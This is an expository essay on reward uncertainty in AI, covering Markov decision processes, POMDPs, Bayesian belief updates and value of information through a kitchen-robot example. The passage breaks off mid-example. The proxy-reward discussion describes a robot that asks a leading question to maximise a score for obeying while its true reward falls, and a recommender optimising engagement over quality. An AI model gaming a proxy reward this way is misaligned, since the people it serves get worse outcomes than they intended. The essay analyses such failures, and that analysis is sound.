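# Reward uncertainty as a hidden parameter: why an agent that must learn what is wanted needs more than a fully observed Markov decision process

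## Decision processes, rewards and hidden states

A machine faces reward uncertainty when it must act well by a standard it does not know for certain. Engineers in artificial intelligence usually write the standard as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing that can happen, and use an optimisation algorithm to find the behaviour with the highest total. Models of reward uncertainty instead give the machine a set of candidate reward functions and a probability for each, without assuming that it knows which one is right. The machine revises these probabilities based on what a person does, how the person corrects it, and what the person answers when asked.

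The question goes back to a problem that the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed in 1998, called inverse reinforcement learning. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the problem as determining which reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Russell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, then applied the idea to machines that serve people, in a 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and a 2017 paper on inverse reward design. All of this work builds on an older mathematical model, the Markov decision process.

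### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of choices made one after another in a world that responds partly by chance. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, builds it from these parts, together with a probability distribution over starting states:

- A finite set $S$ of states. A state describes the situation at one moment, in as much detail as the problem needs.
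- A finite set $A$ of actions.
- Transition probabilities $P(s,a,s')$: the chance that the next state is $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.
- A reward function $r(s,a,s')$, which attaches a number to each such step.
- A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about a third.

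"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached the current state.

Definitions of a Markov decision process (MDP) differ in small ways, such as whether the reward depends on the whole step or only on the state. Terminology also varies, which can mislead. Ramachandran and Amir use "Markov decision process" for the model without a reward function and "Markov decision *problem*" for the model with one. Here an MDP always includes its reward function. The agent sees the state at every step, and both $r$ and $P$ are part of the problem statement.

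A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In full generality it can look at everything that has happened so far, meaning every state visited and every action taken, and it can choose at random. At the other extreme is a policy that assigns one fixed action to each state and ignores the past. There are only $|A|^{|S|}$ policies of this simple kind, whereas the number of possible histories grows without limit. The value of a policy $\pi$ in a state $s$ is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows $\pi$:

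$$v^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \cdots\bigr],$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ of a run that begins in $s$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all such runs, weighted by their probability under $\pi$.

An optimal policy is one whose expected total no other policy exceeds.

Grand-Clément gives a three-state example where the definition is easy to apply. From a start state the agent moves either to a good state, which gives a reward of 1, or to a bad state, which gives 0, and then it returns to the start. One action leads to the good state with probability $p$, the other with probability $1-p$. Always taking the first action has value $\gamma p/(1-\gamma^2)$ from the start. With $p = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this is about 3.8, compared with about 0.9 for always taking the second action. Remembering its past would not help the agent do better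 than always taking the first action, since each return to the start presents the same choice.

That observation holds in general. **A finite discounted MDP always has an optimal policy that depends on the current state alone.** It can even be deterministic, and the same policy is optimal from every starting state. The proof that Grand-Clément gives turns on the Bellman equation, which defines the best achievable value in terms of itself:

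$$v(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\bigr].$$

The equation has exactly one solution, $v^*$, because applying its right-hand side to any two guesses at $v$ shrinks the largest gap between them by at least the factor $\gamma$, so repeated application brings all guesses to the same limit. A policy that takes a maximising action in each state achieves $v^*$, and no policy can do better by using memory. Whatever the history, the same actions are available in state $s$ and have the same consequences, so the expected reward for one step plus the discounted $v^*$ of the next state is at most $v^*(s)$. Repeating the argument extends this bound to any number of steps, and the part of the total not yet covered vanishes because it is multiplied by ever higher powers of $\gamma$.

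The proof assumes that the agent observes the state and that rewards and transition probabilities depend only on the state and the chosen action. In an MDP, the agent therefore loses nothing by following a policy that uses only the current state and ignores evidence about the past.

### The reward function, the reward signal and what the person wants

The word "reward" does duty for several things, and arguments about reward uncertainty go wrong when they slide from one to another.

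The reward function specifies a reward for every possible step, including steps the agent never takes. Multiplying all these rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change the optimal policies of a discounted MDP.

A reward signal is the stream of numbers a learner receives as it acts. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes a common arrangement in which a human expert gives positive numbers for desirable actions and negative numbers for undesirable ones, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains on them. The learner does not need the full table of rewards in advance, since it discovers the entries one at a time for the things it tries.

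This makes "the agent does not know the reward" ambiguous. In the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) describes ordinary reinforcement learning as learning to behave optimally in an unknown domain from a known or observed reward. He contrasts this with learning by watching someone else act, where the learner typically does not know the reward function. In the first case, an agent that does not know the reward for an action can try the action and observe the reward. Reward uncertainty becomes a problem of its own in the second case, where the agent observes no reward and has to infer it from other kinds of evidence.

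What the person wants may differ from both the reward function and the reward signal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a co-author of the two Berkeley papers, centred his doctoral dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), on the difference between the specified goal and the intended goal. His example is systems that recommend content online. The designers want good content but specify it as content that people will interact with. The reward function therefore rewards interaction, and the signal is the record of interactions as they come in. Neither measures whether the content was good, and a lot of the most engaging material turned out to have undesirable properties. Hadfield-Menell adds that the system does not exploit this gap out of malice, since the true goal is unobserved and no gap exists from the system's perspective.

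The reward function that the designer wrote down is usually called the *proxy reward*, and a function that would capture what the person wants is called the *true reward*. Talking about a true reward assumes that some reward function does capture what the person wants, which is a substantial simplification of human wishes. The models adopt this assumption and represent the agent as uncertain about which reward function is the right one.

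### Hidden states and beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) extends the MDP to include relevant facts that the agent cannot see. The model came from operations research, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applied it to choosing actions in artificial intelligence. A POMDP has all the parts of an MDP, plus a set of possible observations and an observation model, which specifies the probability of each observation given the state (and, in many versions, the action just taken). The agent sees only the observations and has to infer the state from them.

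Earlier observations may now contain information that the latest one lacks. As Hadfield-Menell notes, a policy that depends on the latest observation alone is therefore generally suboptimal, and the best policy may need the full record of observations and actions. The number of possible records grows exponentially with time, but the agent can compress its record without loss into a *belief*, which is the probability distribution over states given everything it has seen and done so far. A classic result is that an optimal policy can choose actions from the belief alone.

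A POMDP is therefore equivalent to a fully observed decision process whose states are beliefs. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which uses this construction to help language models plan, calls this process the belief MDP. But even a problem with two hidden states has a continuum of beliefs, one for every probability between 0 and 1. Hadfield-Menell points out that algorithms can solve ordinary MDPs in polynomial time, while POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for PSPACE-complete problems. With an infinite horizon, the exact problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case.

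A POMDP is hard to solve because there are so many plans to compare. Evaluating one given plan is much easier. A plan $\sigma$ specifies an action for every observation that might come, and its value $\alpha_\sigma(s)$ can be computed separately for each hidden state $s$. The plan's value under a belief $b$ is the average of these values, weighted by the belief, $\sum_s b(s)\,\alpha_\sigma(s)$.

Updating the belief takes two operations. The agent first predicts how the state may have moved since the last step, and then it corrects the prediction in the light of the new observation $o$:

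$$b_{t+1}(s') \;\propto\; P(o \mid s', a)\sum_{s} P(s,a,s')\, b_t(s).$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to": the agent divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

To represent an unknown reward in this framework, Hadfield-Menell introduces a parameter $\theta$ that specifies one reward function from a family, and treats $\theta$ as an unobserved part of the state. The full state is the pair $(s,\theta)$. The agent may fully observe the physical part $s$, as in an MDP, so that only $\theta$ is hidden. The agent's belief is a probability distribution over the possible values of $\theta$, starting from a prior that it holds before seeing any evidence.

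Since $\theta$ does not change during the task, the prediction step has nothing to do. The chance of moving from one value of $\theta$ to another is zero, the sum collapses to a single term, and what remains is Bayes' rule in its plainest form:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) = \frac{P(o \mid \theta, a)\; b_t(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(o \mid \theta', a)\; b_t(\theta')}.$$

The same simplification applies whenever the hidden fact does not change while the agent investigates it. *Case-Guided Sequential Assay Planning in Drug Discovery* (2026) derives it for choosing which laboratory tests to run, where the hidden state is also static.

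The new probability of each candidate $\theta$ is proportional to its old probability times the probability of the evidence under that candidate. If an observation is equally probable under every value of $\theta$, the belief doesn't change. A candidate with prior probability zero stays at zero, whatever the evidence. The agent cannot perform the update without an observation model, which is an assumption about how what people say or do depends on what they want.

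### A kitchen robot

A small example with invented numbers has all of these parts. A kitchen robot must serve one of two dishes, A or B. The person wants only one of them, and the parameter $\theta$ is that dish. The robot's prior is one half for each. It has three actions, whose rewards depend on $\theta$ as follows.

| Action | Reward if θ = A | Reward if θ = B |
|---|---|---|
| Serve dish A | +1 | −1 |
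| Serve dish B | −1 | +1 |
| Ask the person | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Serving a dish ends the task, and rewards are not discounted. Asking leaves the kitchen unchanged and produces an observation, which is the person's reply. The reply names the dish the person wants with probability 0.8 and the other dish with probability 0.2, perhaps because the kitchen is noisy.

The robot can see everything in the kitchen and has the whole table above, but it doesn't know which column applies. A reward signal doesn't help, because the +1 or −1 comes only after the robot has served a dish and has no choice left to make. The penalty for asking is the same in both columns, so before serving, the robot can learn about $\theta$ only from the reply to its question.

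Suppose that the robot asks and the person replies "A". If $\theta$ is A, that reply had probability 0.8; if $\theta$ is B, it had probability 0.2. Multiplying each by the prior gives $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ and $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, which add up to 0.5. The new belief that the person wants dish A is therefore

$$b(\theta = A) = \frac{0.4}{0.5} = 0.8,$$

up from 0.5, and the belief in dish B falls to 0.2.

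## Why a fully observed process cannot represent an unknown reward

The kitchen robot should serve dish A after hearing "A" and dish B after hearing "B". The state of the kitchen and the actions open to the robot are the same in both cases. A policy that maps the state of the kitchen to an action therefore serves the same dish after either reply, and with a prior of one half on each dish, it serves the wrong one half the time.

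Let $S$ be the set of physical situations, described without any record of the evidence the agent has received. Suppose that evidence about $\theta$ will arrive, and that some policy that responds to it earns strictly more, on average over the agent's belief, than every policy that ignores it. **Then no MDP with state set $S$ singles out the best behaviour.** Whatever rewards and transition probabilities the designer chooses, the MDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the current physical situation, by the theorem on memoryless policies above. That policy ignores the evidence, so in the real problem it earns less on average than the best policy that responds to it.

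The condition is "singles out" rather than "makes optimal" because if every reward in an MDP is zero, every policy is optimal. In the kitchen, we can find every reward table that makes the best behaviour optimal. Suppose the robot can ask as often as it likes, so that the kitchen before serving is a single state. The best behaviour sometimes asks in that state, sometimes serves A and sometimes serves B. For it to be optimal in the MDP, all three actions must have the same value there, say $c$. Serving either dish must then give a reward of $c$, and asking, which leads back to a state whose value is $c$, must give a reward of 0. Under any such table, it makes no difference which dish the robot serves or whether it asks first.

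There are several natural ways to try to escape the claim while keeping an ordinary MDP.

### Averaging the candidates

One option is to give the robot the mean reward, the average of the candidate reward functions weighted by its belief. Ramachandran and Amir proved that this is optimal for an agent that must commit to one policy. Their proof does not cover an agent that can change its policy as it learns about the reward.

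Write the reward function as a vector $R$ with one entry per state, and let $T^\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows a fixed policy $\pi$. The value of $\pi$ satisfies $V^\pi = R + \gamma T^\pi V^\pi$, so

$$V^\pi = (I - \gamma T^\pi)^{-1} R.$$

For a single starting state $s$ this gives $V^\pi(s,R) = w(s,\pi)\cdot R$, where $w(s,\pi)$ is a row of the inverse matrix. Its entries are the discounted numbers of visits that the agent can expect to make to each state. They depend on the policy and on how the world works, and $R$ does not enter into them. Value is therefore linear in reward, and averaging over the belief gives

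$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[V^\pi(s,R)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[w(s,\pi)\cdot R\bigr] = w(s,\pi)\cdot \mathbb{E}[R].$$

The right-hand side is the value of $\pi$ in the MDP that uses the mean reward function. A policy that is optimal in this MDP also has the highest expected value under the uncertain reward, from every starting state.

(The theorem as Ramachandran and Amir state it is stronger, and too strong. They measure a policy's loss by the vector of its shortfalls from the optimum, one entry per state, and assert that the mean-reward policy minimises the expected length of this vector in every $p$-norm. The argument works when length means the plain sum of the shortfalls. It can fail for the ordinary Euclidean length. Take two equally likely reward functions and two states. In the first state, the mean-reward policy falls short by 0 under one reward function and 1 under the other. In the second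 state, one action falls short by 1 and 0, and another by 0 and 1.1. The mean reward favours the former, since 0.5 is less than 0.55. The Euclidean length is then 1 either way, whereas the other action would give 0 or about 1.49, which averages 0.74. Nothing below depends on this.)

In the kitchen example, the mean reward is 0 for serving either A or B and −0.1 for asking. Asking leaves the agent in the same state with a lower total reward, so the optimal policy in the mean-reward MDP never asks. It serves either dish immediately and has a value of 0.

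The robot can do better, because the proof assumes that the visit counts $w$ are the same for every candidate reward function. That is true of a policy that ignores evidence. It is false of a robot that asks once and serves what the reply names, since the replies depend on $\theta$ and the robot's actions depend on the replies. Such a robot serves dish A with probability 0.8 if $\theta$ is A and with probability 0.2 if $\theta$ is B. Dish A pays +1 in the first case and −1 in the second, so its average contribution is $\tfrac12(0.8) - \tfrac12(0.2) = 0.3$, even though the average pay for dish A is 0. Dish B contributes another 0.3. In general,

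$$\mathbb{E}[w_\theta\cdot R_\theta] = \mathbb{E}[w_\theta]\cdot\mathbb{E}[R_\theta] + \sum_i \operatorname{Cov}(w_{\theta,i},R_{\theta,i}),$$

where $w_\theta$ counts what the agent does when $\theta$ is the true parameter. Averaging the rewards keeps the first term and throws away the covariance, which is where all of the robot's gain comes from.

The theorem therefore holds provided that the agent will get no further evidence about $\theta$, or cannot act on it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) states this condition when it applies the theorem to a robot that works alone after training and gets no more observations of its reward. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) makes the same distinction between acting with and without further evidence. It considers software that must choose on behalf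 of a user whose utility function it does not know, and that can question the user first, with a penalty for each question. If the software must decide now, it needs only the mean utility function, because expected utility is linear in the utility function.

Even then, the theorem covers only expected reward, and an agent that plans cautiously against bad cases needs more of the belief than its mean. Averaging also requires the candidates to share a scale. Multiplying one candidate's rewards by ten leaves its optimal policies unchanged but changes the mean. If the rewards in the kitchen example's column for $\theta = B$ were ±10, the mean reward before any questions would be 4.5 for dish B and −4.5 for dish A. Boutilier concedes that taking the expectation needs "calibration assumptions" and suggests that readers uneasy about this think of utility as money.

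### Showing the parameter, hiding it or guessing it

Another approach is to put $\theta$ into the state, which becomes the pair (kitchen, $\theta$). Rewards then depend only on the state and the action, and the result is a valid MDP. Its optimal policy serves A when $\theta$ is A and B when $\theta$ is B, for a value of 1. This robot never asks either, because it can see $\theta$ and so already knows which dish the person wants. The model no longer includes the uncertainty that the designer set out to represent.

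The designer might keep $\theta$ in the state and forbid policies to use it. If that is the only change, the robot's policies can depend only on the kitchen, and the best of these has value 0. Choosing actions at random doesn't help. Kaelbling and colleagues note that randomness can help a robot that has no memory and keeps meeting corridors that look alike, because it will sometimes act correctly in each. But a kitchen robot that ignores the replies serves dish A equally often whether $\theta$ is A or B, so its average reward from serving is 0, and each question reduces its total reward by 0.1.

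To let the robot use the replies it hears, the designer has to specify how probable each reply is under each $\theta$, which makes the model a POMDP by definition. In Hadfield-Menell's "supervision-POMDP", for example, the hidden state is the person's $\theta$, the observations are the person's orders, and the observation model is the person's policy for giving orders. The orders give the robot information but don't otherwise change the world.

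Treating the most probable value of $\theta$ as the truth discards the agent's degree of confidence and, in some problems, rewards the agent for not looking. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, give an example in which an agent must drive through a crossing, collect a package and drive home without passing a red light. The agent can see only forwards. If the light is green more often than red, an agent that rounds its beliefs to the likelier value can reverse through the crossing and conclude that it did not pass a red light. The hidden fact in this example is the agent's progress through a task with known rules, not an unknown reward parameter, but rounding a belief about $\theta$ would cause the same problems.

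In posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, the agent draws one candidate at random in proportion to its belief and follows the policy that would be optimal if that candidate were true. Ambrogioni (2021), in *Knowledge is Reward*, points out that such an agent cannot learn to ask questions or consult a map, because these actions are not optimal in any environment the agent already knows. Likewise, in the kitchen, asking is not the best first action for either value of $\theta$. It becomes the best action only when the robot does not know which dish the person wants.

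### Paying for questions, or for replies

The mean-reward robot never asks, and a bonus for asking would give it no reason to use the reply. Suppose the robot may ask once, and the physical state records whether it has asked but not what the reply was. A bonus of 0.3 outweighs the penalty of 0.1 for asking, so the robot asks. It then reaches the same state whatever the reply, and in that state both dishes have a mean reward of 0. A memoryless policy serves the same dish after either reply. Under the person's actual preferences, that behaviour is worth −0.1, which is worse than not asking. Serving the dish the person named is also optimal in this MDP, but only because the two dishes tie. If the robot may ask without limit, the same bonus makes it ask forever and never serve dinner.

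A working bonus exists, but it must depend on the agent's belief. Ambrogioni contrasts it with the curiosity bonuses common in reinforcement learning, which reward information for its own sake. His method values information by the extra reward it lets the agent collect. At each step, it calculates the reward an agent could expect if it stopped learning, drew one candidate from its current belief and acted on it to the end, and then compares this expected reward before and after the new evidence. In the kitchen, the expected reward is 0 before the first reply. After the first reply, the belief is 0.8 to 0.2, a random draw from it is right with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, and the expected reward rises to 0.36. The first question therefore earns $0.36 - 0.1 = 0.26$. If the robot asks again, it earns about 0.32 when the second reply agrees with the first and −0.46 when it disagrees. A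 reward function defined on the kitchen alone cannot assign these three different amounts to the same action in the same kitchen.

A designer might instead give the robot 1 point whenever it serves the dish that the person named. This works tolerably well with the ordinary question. The robot asks, obeys and scores 0.9 after the penalty for asking, while its true expected reward is 0.5. The design fails if the robot can also ask a leading question. It holds up dish A and says "This one?", which carries a penalty of only 0.05, and the person politely says "A" whatever they want. The robot prefers this question because it scores 0.95, but its true expected reward falls to −0.05. A robot that treats replies as evidence about $\theta$ has no reason to ask the leading question, since the answer is equally probable under both values of $\theta$.

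### What a question is worth

The value of information is the gain in expected reward from receiving evidence before choosing. Boutilier computes it for one question by averaging the best expected utility after each possible response and subtracting the best expected utility available now. In the kitchen, the robot's expected reward is 0 if it serves at once. After either reply, it is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ if the robot serves the dish named. The first question is therefore worth 0.6, or 0.5 after subtracting the 0.1 penalty for asking.

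Boutilier warns that an agent that scores questions one at a time like this may stop asking too early, because information sometimes helps only when several pieces are combined. The kitchen robot has this problem as soon as it has heard "A". A second reply will agree with the first with probability $0.8\times0.8 + 0.2\times0.2 = 0.68$. The belief in A then rises to 16/17, and serving A has an expected reward of $15/17 \approx 0.88$. With probability 0.32 the second reply disagrees, the belief returns to one half, and serving has an expected reward of 0. The average is $0.68 \times 15/17 = 0.6$, which is what the robot already expected without asking. The second question alone therefore adds nothing to the expected reward from serving, and asking it subtracts 0.1.

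But a robot that can go on asking does not have to accept 0 after a disagreement. It is back where it began, and it can ask again. Let $V_0$ be the value of the starting position with unlimited questions, and $V_1$ the value when one dish leads by a single reply. If the robot stops at a lead of two, then

$$V_0 = -0.1 + V_1, \qquad V_1 = -0.1 + 0.68\cdot\tfrac{15}{17} + 0.32\,V_0.$$

Substituting gives $0.68\,V_0 = 0.4$, so $V_0 = 10/17 \approx 0.588$. The robot asks almost three questions on average. It should wait for a lead of two, because serving at that point is worth 0.88, whereas asking one more question and then continuing optimally is worth about 0.80. Waiting for a lead of three from the start would yield only 0.485 in total.

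| Questions allowed | Best expected reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| No limit | 0.588 |

A second question adds no value unless the robot can also ask a third. With this penalty per question, no number of questions raises the robot's value to 1, the value of seeing $\theta$ from the start. Ambrogioni gives the general result that, on average, an agent that must learn about its environment never does better than one that knows it fully.

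These figures assume that each reply errs independently of the others. But a person who misunderstood the question the first time may misunderstand it every time. If the second reply always repeats the first, a robot that assumes independence hears the same answer twice and serves, believing the answer with probability 16/17 when the true probability is still 0.8. After two questions, its expected reward is $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$, less than if it had stopped at one. Li and colleagues describe the same mistake in a mining task. An agent that wrongly takes a square for gold can dig there repeatedly, growing more confident with each dig, although either all digs in that square produce gold or none do.

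Real agents seldom have an action as cleanly informative as the robot's question. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the POMDP framework does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because in general every action does both. For example, a robot loses time when it stops to ask a question, and it learns about the route when it drives into a dead end. The agent has to weigh reward, information and changes to the world together, so a designer can seldom calculate the value of information separately and add it on.

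### The belief MDP

The strongest objection to the claim is that it proves too little to deserve its name. Every POMDP is equivalent to its belief MDP, as described earlier, and the belief MDP *is* fully observed. Boutilier uses the construction for unknown preferences in particular. The user's utility function is the hidden state, it never changes, and the optimal value obeys ordinary Bellman equations over beliefs. For the kitchen, leaving out discounting, they read

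$$V(b) = \max\Bigl\{\max_{d}\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,r_\theta(d),\;\; -0.1 + \sum_{o} P(o\mid b)\,V(b_o)\Bigr\},$$

where $d$ is a dish, $r_\theta(d)$ is its reward under $\theta$, $o$ is a reply and $b_o$ is the belief after that reply.

If the robot may ask only one question, the belief MDP fits in a small table. It has three states before serving, and the robot can tell them apart.

| State | Serve A | Serve B | Ask |
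|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | −0.1, then "heard A" or "heard B" with probability ½ each |
| Heard A | +0.6 | −0.6 | not available |
| Heard B | −0.6 | +0.6 | not available |

This is an ordinary MDP. Under its best memoryless policy, the robot asks at the start and serves the indicated dish, for a value of 0.5, as in the POMDP. Even the unlimited version is manageable, because the robot's belief depends only on how many more replies have favored one dish than the other. Five states, for leads from two for A to two for B, are enough to describe what the robot does. According to the objection, a fully observed process can therefore represent an unknown reward.

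All of this is correct, and it shows that the limitation lies in the choice of state, not in MDPs as mathematical objects. Every MDP in the earlier attempts either used physical situations as its states or made $\theta$ visible. The belief MDP gets the right answer because its states summarise evidence. The same is true of an MDP whose states are complete histories, or one for a kitchen where the person writes the reply on a wall slate, since a state that includes the slate contains a record of the evidence.

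Despite this objection, the designer still needs a hidden parameter to construct the belief MDP. Serving always brings a reward of +1 or −1, and the 0.6 in the table is the average of the two under the belief after one reply. To calculate it, the designer must already have chosen the candidate reward functions, the prior and the probability of each reply under each candidate. If the replies were right 90% of the time, the entry would be 0.8. If instead the prior had favoured dish A by 0.7 to 0.3, the expected reward for serving the named dish would be about 0.81 after "A" and 0.26 after "B". The entries change even though the person's wishes do not, because the reward function of the belief MDP mixes those wishes with the agent's information about them.

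The rewards and the reliability of the replies cannot be separated from the table alone. In a second kitchen, the replies are always right but the person cares less about dinner, so the right dish gives a reward of +0.6 and the wrong one −0.6. With one question allowed, its belief MDP is identical to the one above. If both robots may ask a second and third question, the first gains because its replies are unreliable, while the second gains nothing because it has known the answer since the first reply. A designer who kept only the table could not tell which robot should go on asking, but could tell from the POMDP, which keeps the rewards and the observation model separate.

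Rewriting the problem over beliefs can also make it much larger. Boutilier uses standard gambles, which ask the user to choose between a given outcome for certain and a lottery between the best and worst outcomes. The answer shows, with some chance of error, whether the outcome's utility is above the lottery's probability of giving the best outcome. If the software starts from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) belief about the utilities, each answer cuts the curve in two and raises one part relative to the other, and the number of pieces doubles with every further question. Since utilities and lottery odds both vary continuously, standard POMDP methods don't apply, and he has to approximate the value function.

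### Learners that start without a reward function

Another, more practical objection is that ordinary reinforcement learning programs also start without being given their reward function, yet their designers describe the problem as an MDP without difficulty. It is not obvious why an unknown $\theta$ should be different.

The MDP in that description is the environment the program is learning about. While it learns, the program does not follow a memoryless policy in that environment. It acts differently in the same physical state on its first visit and its thousandth, because in between it has collected samples of the reward, which are also evidence. In Ambrogioni's formal version, an unobserved parameter determines the environment, and the agent's objective is expected reward averaged over its belief about that parameter. The optimal policy is then non-Markov in the physical state, because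 what the agent knows depends on past transitions, but it becomes Markov once the belief is added to the state. The claim therefore covers ordinary learners too. They can end up with a policy on physical states alone because eventually there is little left to learn, which is the condition under which the mean-reward theorem holds. The kitchen robot never reaches that condition, because its only sample of the reward arrives once dinner is on the table.

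Ambrogioni's parameter governs the transition probabilities as well as the rewards, and his argument applies to both in the same way. An agent that knew exactly what the person wanted but not how the kitchen worked would, for the same reason, need its state to include a belief about how the kitchen works.

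## How an unknown reward differs from unknown dynamics

Suppose the kitchen robot knows that the person wants dish A but has to bring it over two thresholds to the dining room on an unfamiliar trolley. The trolley clears each threshold with the same probability $p$. Either its wheels are large enough and $p = 1$, or they are too small and $p = 0$, and the robot gives each case a probability of one half. The robot now knows the reward function but not the transition probabilities. It can treat $p$ as a hidden parameter, just as it treated $\theta$.

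Control theorists worked on this kind of ignorance first. Ambrogioni traces the idea of planning over a state that includes the controller's own belief to dual control theory, which Feldbaum developed in papers of 1960 and 1961. In reinforcement learning the construction goes by the name of Bayes-adaptive MDP. Write $\phi$ for the parameter that fixes the transition probabilities. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, start the agent with a prior over $\phi$ and update it after every transition by Bayes' rule,

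$$b_{t+1}(\phi) \;\propto\; P_\phi(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\; b_t(\phi).$$

The agent then plans in the belief MDP, with $\phi$ in place of $\theta$.

The hidden-parameter MDP, a related model named in Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, describes a family of tasks that differ in some quantity the agent cannot see. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, use it for robots that must discover physical quantities such as friction while pursuing a known reward. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) gives a broader definition for two agents acting together, in which the parameter affects both the transition probabilities and the rewards and may drift during the task. Fixing the parameter at any value gives an ordinary MDP.

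Formally, then, a designer can combine $\phi$ and $\theta$ into one hidden vector. The two still differ in what evidence bears on each and in how each affects the value of a plan.

### Evidence that comes with acting

Ambrogioni's belief update for a combined parameter multiplies the old belief by two likelihoods, one for the reward just received and one for the transition just seen. An agent that sees no reward loses the first factor. The second factor is the same for every value of $\theta$, since a person's wishes do not change how trolleys roll, and so it cancels. The belief about $\theta$ then stays where it was until someone says or does something informative. (There is one exception. If the prior links $\theta$ to $\phi$, as when a kitchen with a powerful wok burner suggests what its owner likes to eat, learning about the kitchen shifts the belief about the owner.)

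By contrast, a single push of the trolley at the first threshold settles $p$ permanently, and the robot would have made that push anyway to deliver dinner. If it can go back and carry a plate by hand when the trolley sticks, it loses little by trying. But pushing the trolley gives it no information about which dish the person wanted. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction for agents that incur a penalty each time they observe a reward. Such an agent still learns the transition probabilities without penalty, and it may do best to learn them first so that it can better choose which rewards to observe later.

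All this assumes that the agent sees the state. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (Ryabchenko and Mou, 2025) studies agents that see the full state only occasionally, with a probability that depends on their chosen action. *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) attaches a cost to observing the next state, like the cost of a medical test. Free evidence about dynamics therefore depends on full observation, and an agent that lacks it may incur costs to learn about the dynamics as well as the reward.

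### Evidence that needs an interpreter

The agent needs only the candidate dynamics to update its belief about $\phi$. Yu and colleagues write the probability of a run as the probability of its starting state, times the policy's probabilities of choosing the actions taken, times the transition probabilities. Only the transition probabilities depend on $\phi$, so the agent can score a candidate $\phi$ by how well it predicts events. The agent can use the same candidate to plan.

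A candidate reward function makes no such predictions. If $\theta$ is A, dish A gives a reward of +1, but that implies nothing about what anyone will say when the robot asks. The reply raised the robot's belief in A to 0.8 only because the robot also assumed that people name the dish they want four times out of five. In another household, people might instead name the leftovers they want to get rid of, with the same reliability. The reward table would be the same, but if the person said "A", the robot's belief in A should fall to 0.2.

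An agent learning dynamics can also need a model of how its observations relate to the world, for example when it relies on a poor camera or thermometer. An engineer can test a thermometer in water of known temperature, but nobody can test a model of a person against a reward parameter $\theta$ known independently of what that person says and does. An experimenter can come close by paying volunteers to pursue a stated goal, but must then assume that people pursue their own goals in the same way.

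### Errors that nothing corrects

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained a simulated robot to water plants on a ten-by-ten grid. The reward was +1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor, but the robot saw these rewards only in the left half of the grid. In one version, the right half contained four cacti, and the reward for watering one was −1, which the robot never saw. Over about five million training steps, it kept watering the cacti about as often as the plants, although they looked different to it.

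The robot's reward model was almost perfect wherever it could be checked. Its squared error on the rewards the robot could not see was more than two billion times its error on those it could. The ratio is this large mainly because the error on the visible rewards was tiny. If the predictions stay in the range of the rewards, a squared error cannot exceed 4, so the visible error must have been about two billionths at most. Good performance on the left, where the robot could see the rewards, therefore gave no warning of the errors on the right, where it could not. If the robot had learned a wrong model of how fast a cactus dries out, it would have discovered the mistake by looking at the cactus.

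When the reward function is known, the dynamics affect a policy's value only through the probabilities of the runs that the policy produces, and the agent observes those runs. If two dynamics models give the same probabilities to every run under the current policy, they also give that policy the same value. Yu and colleagues find that in many robots the data are informative about only a few physical parameters, and that different parameter settings can produce nearly indistinguishable behaviour. This is often tolerable, because the robot can still predict what will happen even if it cannot tell which setting is responsible.

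Errors about the dynamics can be harmful. A robot that wrongly believes a trolley will stick may never push it, and so never find out that it moves. Two settings of the dynamics parameters that predict the same motion on a dry floor may predict different motion on ice. But these errors concern things the agent has not done. Two reward functions can both fit everything the agent will ever see and still assign different values to the policy it is already following.

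### Averaging over possible worlds

Unknown rewards are easier to handle than unknown dynamics in one respect, although they have looked harder so far. Value is linear in the reward function, so an agent that will get no further evidence can plan with the mean reward, but it generally cannot plan with mean dynamics.

In a variant of the trolley example, the robot must commit to a choice before the first push. Dinner delivered by trolley is worth 1, and a stuck trolley is worth 0. The robot can instead carry a smaller plate by hand, which is certain to arrive and is worth 0.4. These numbers, like the trolley, are invented for illustration.

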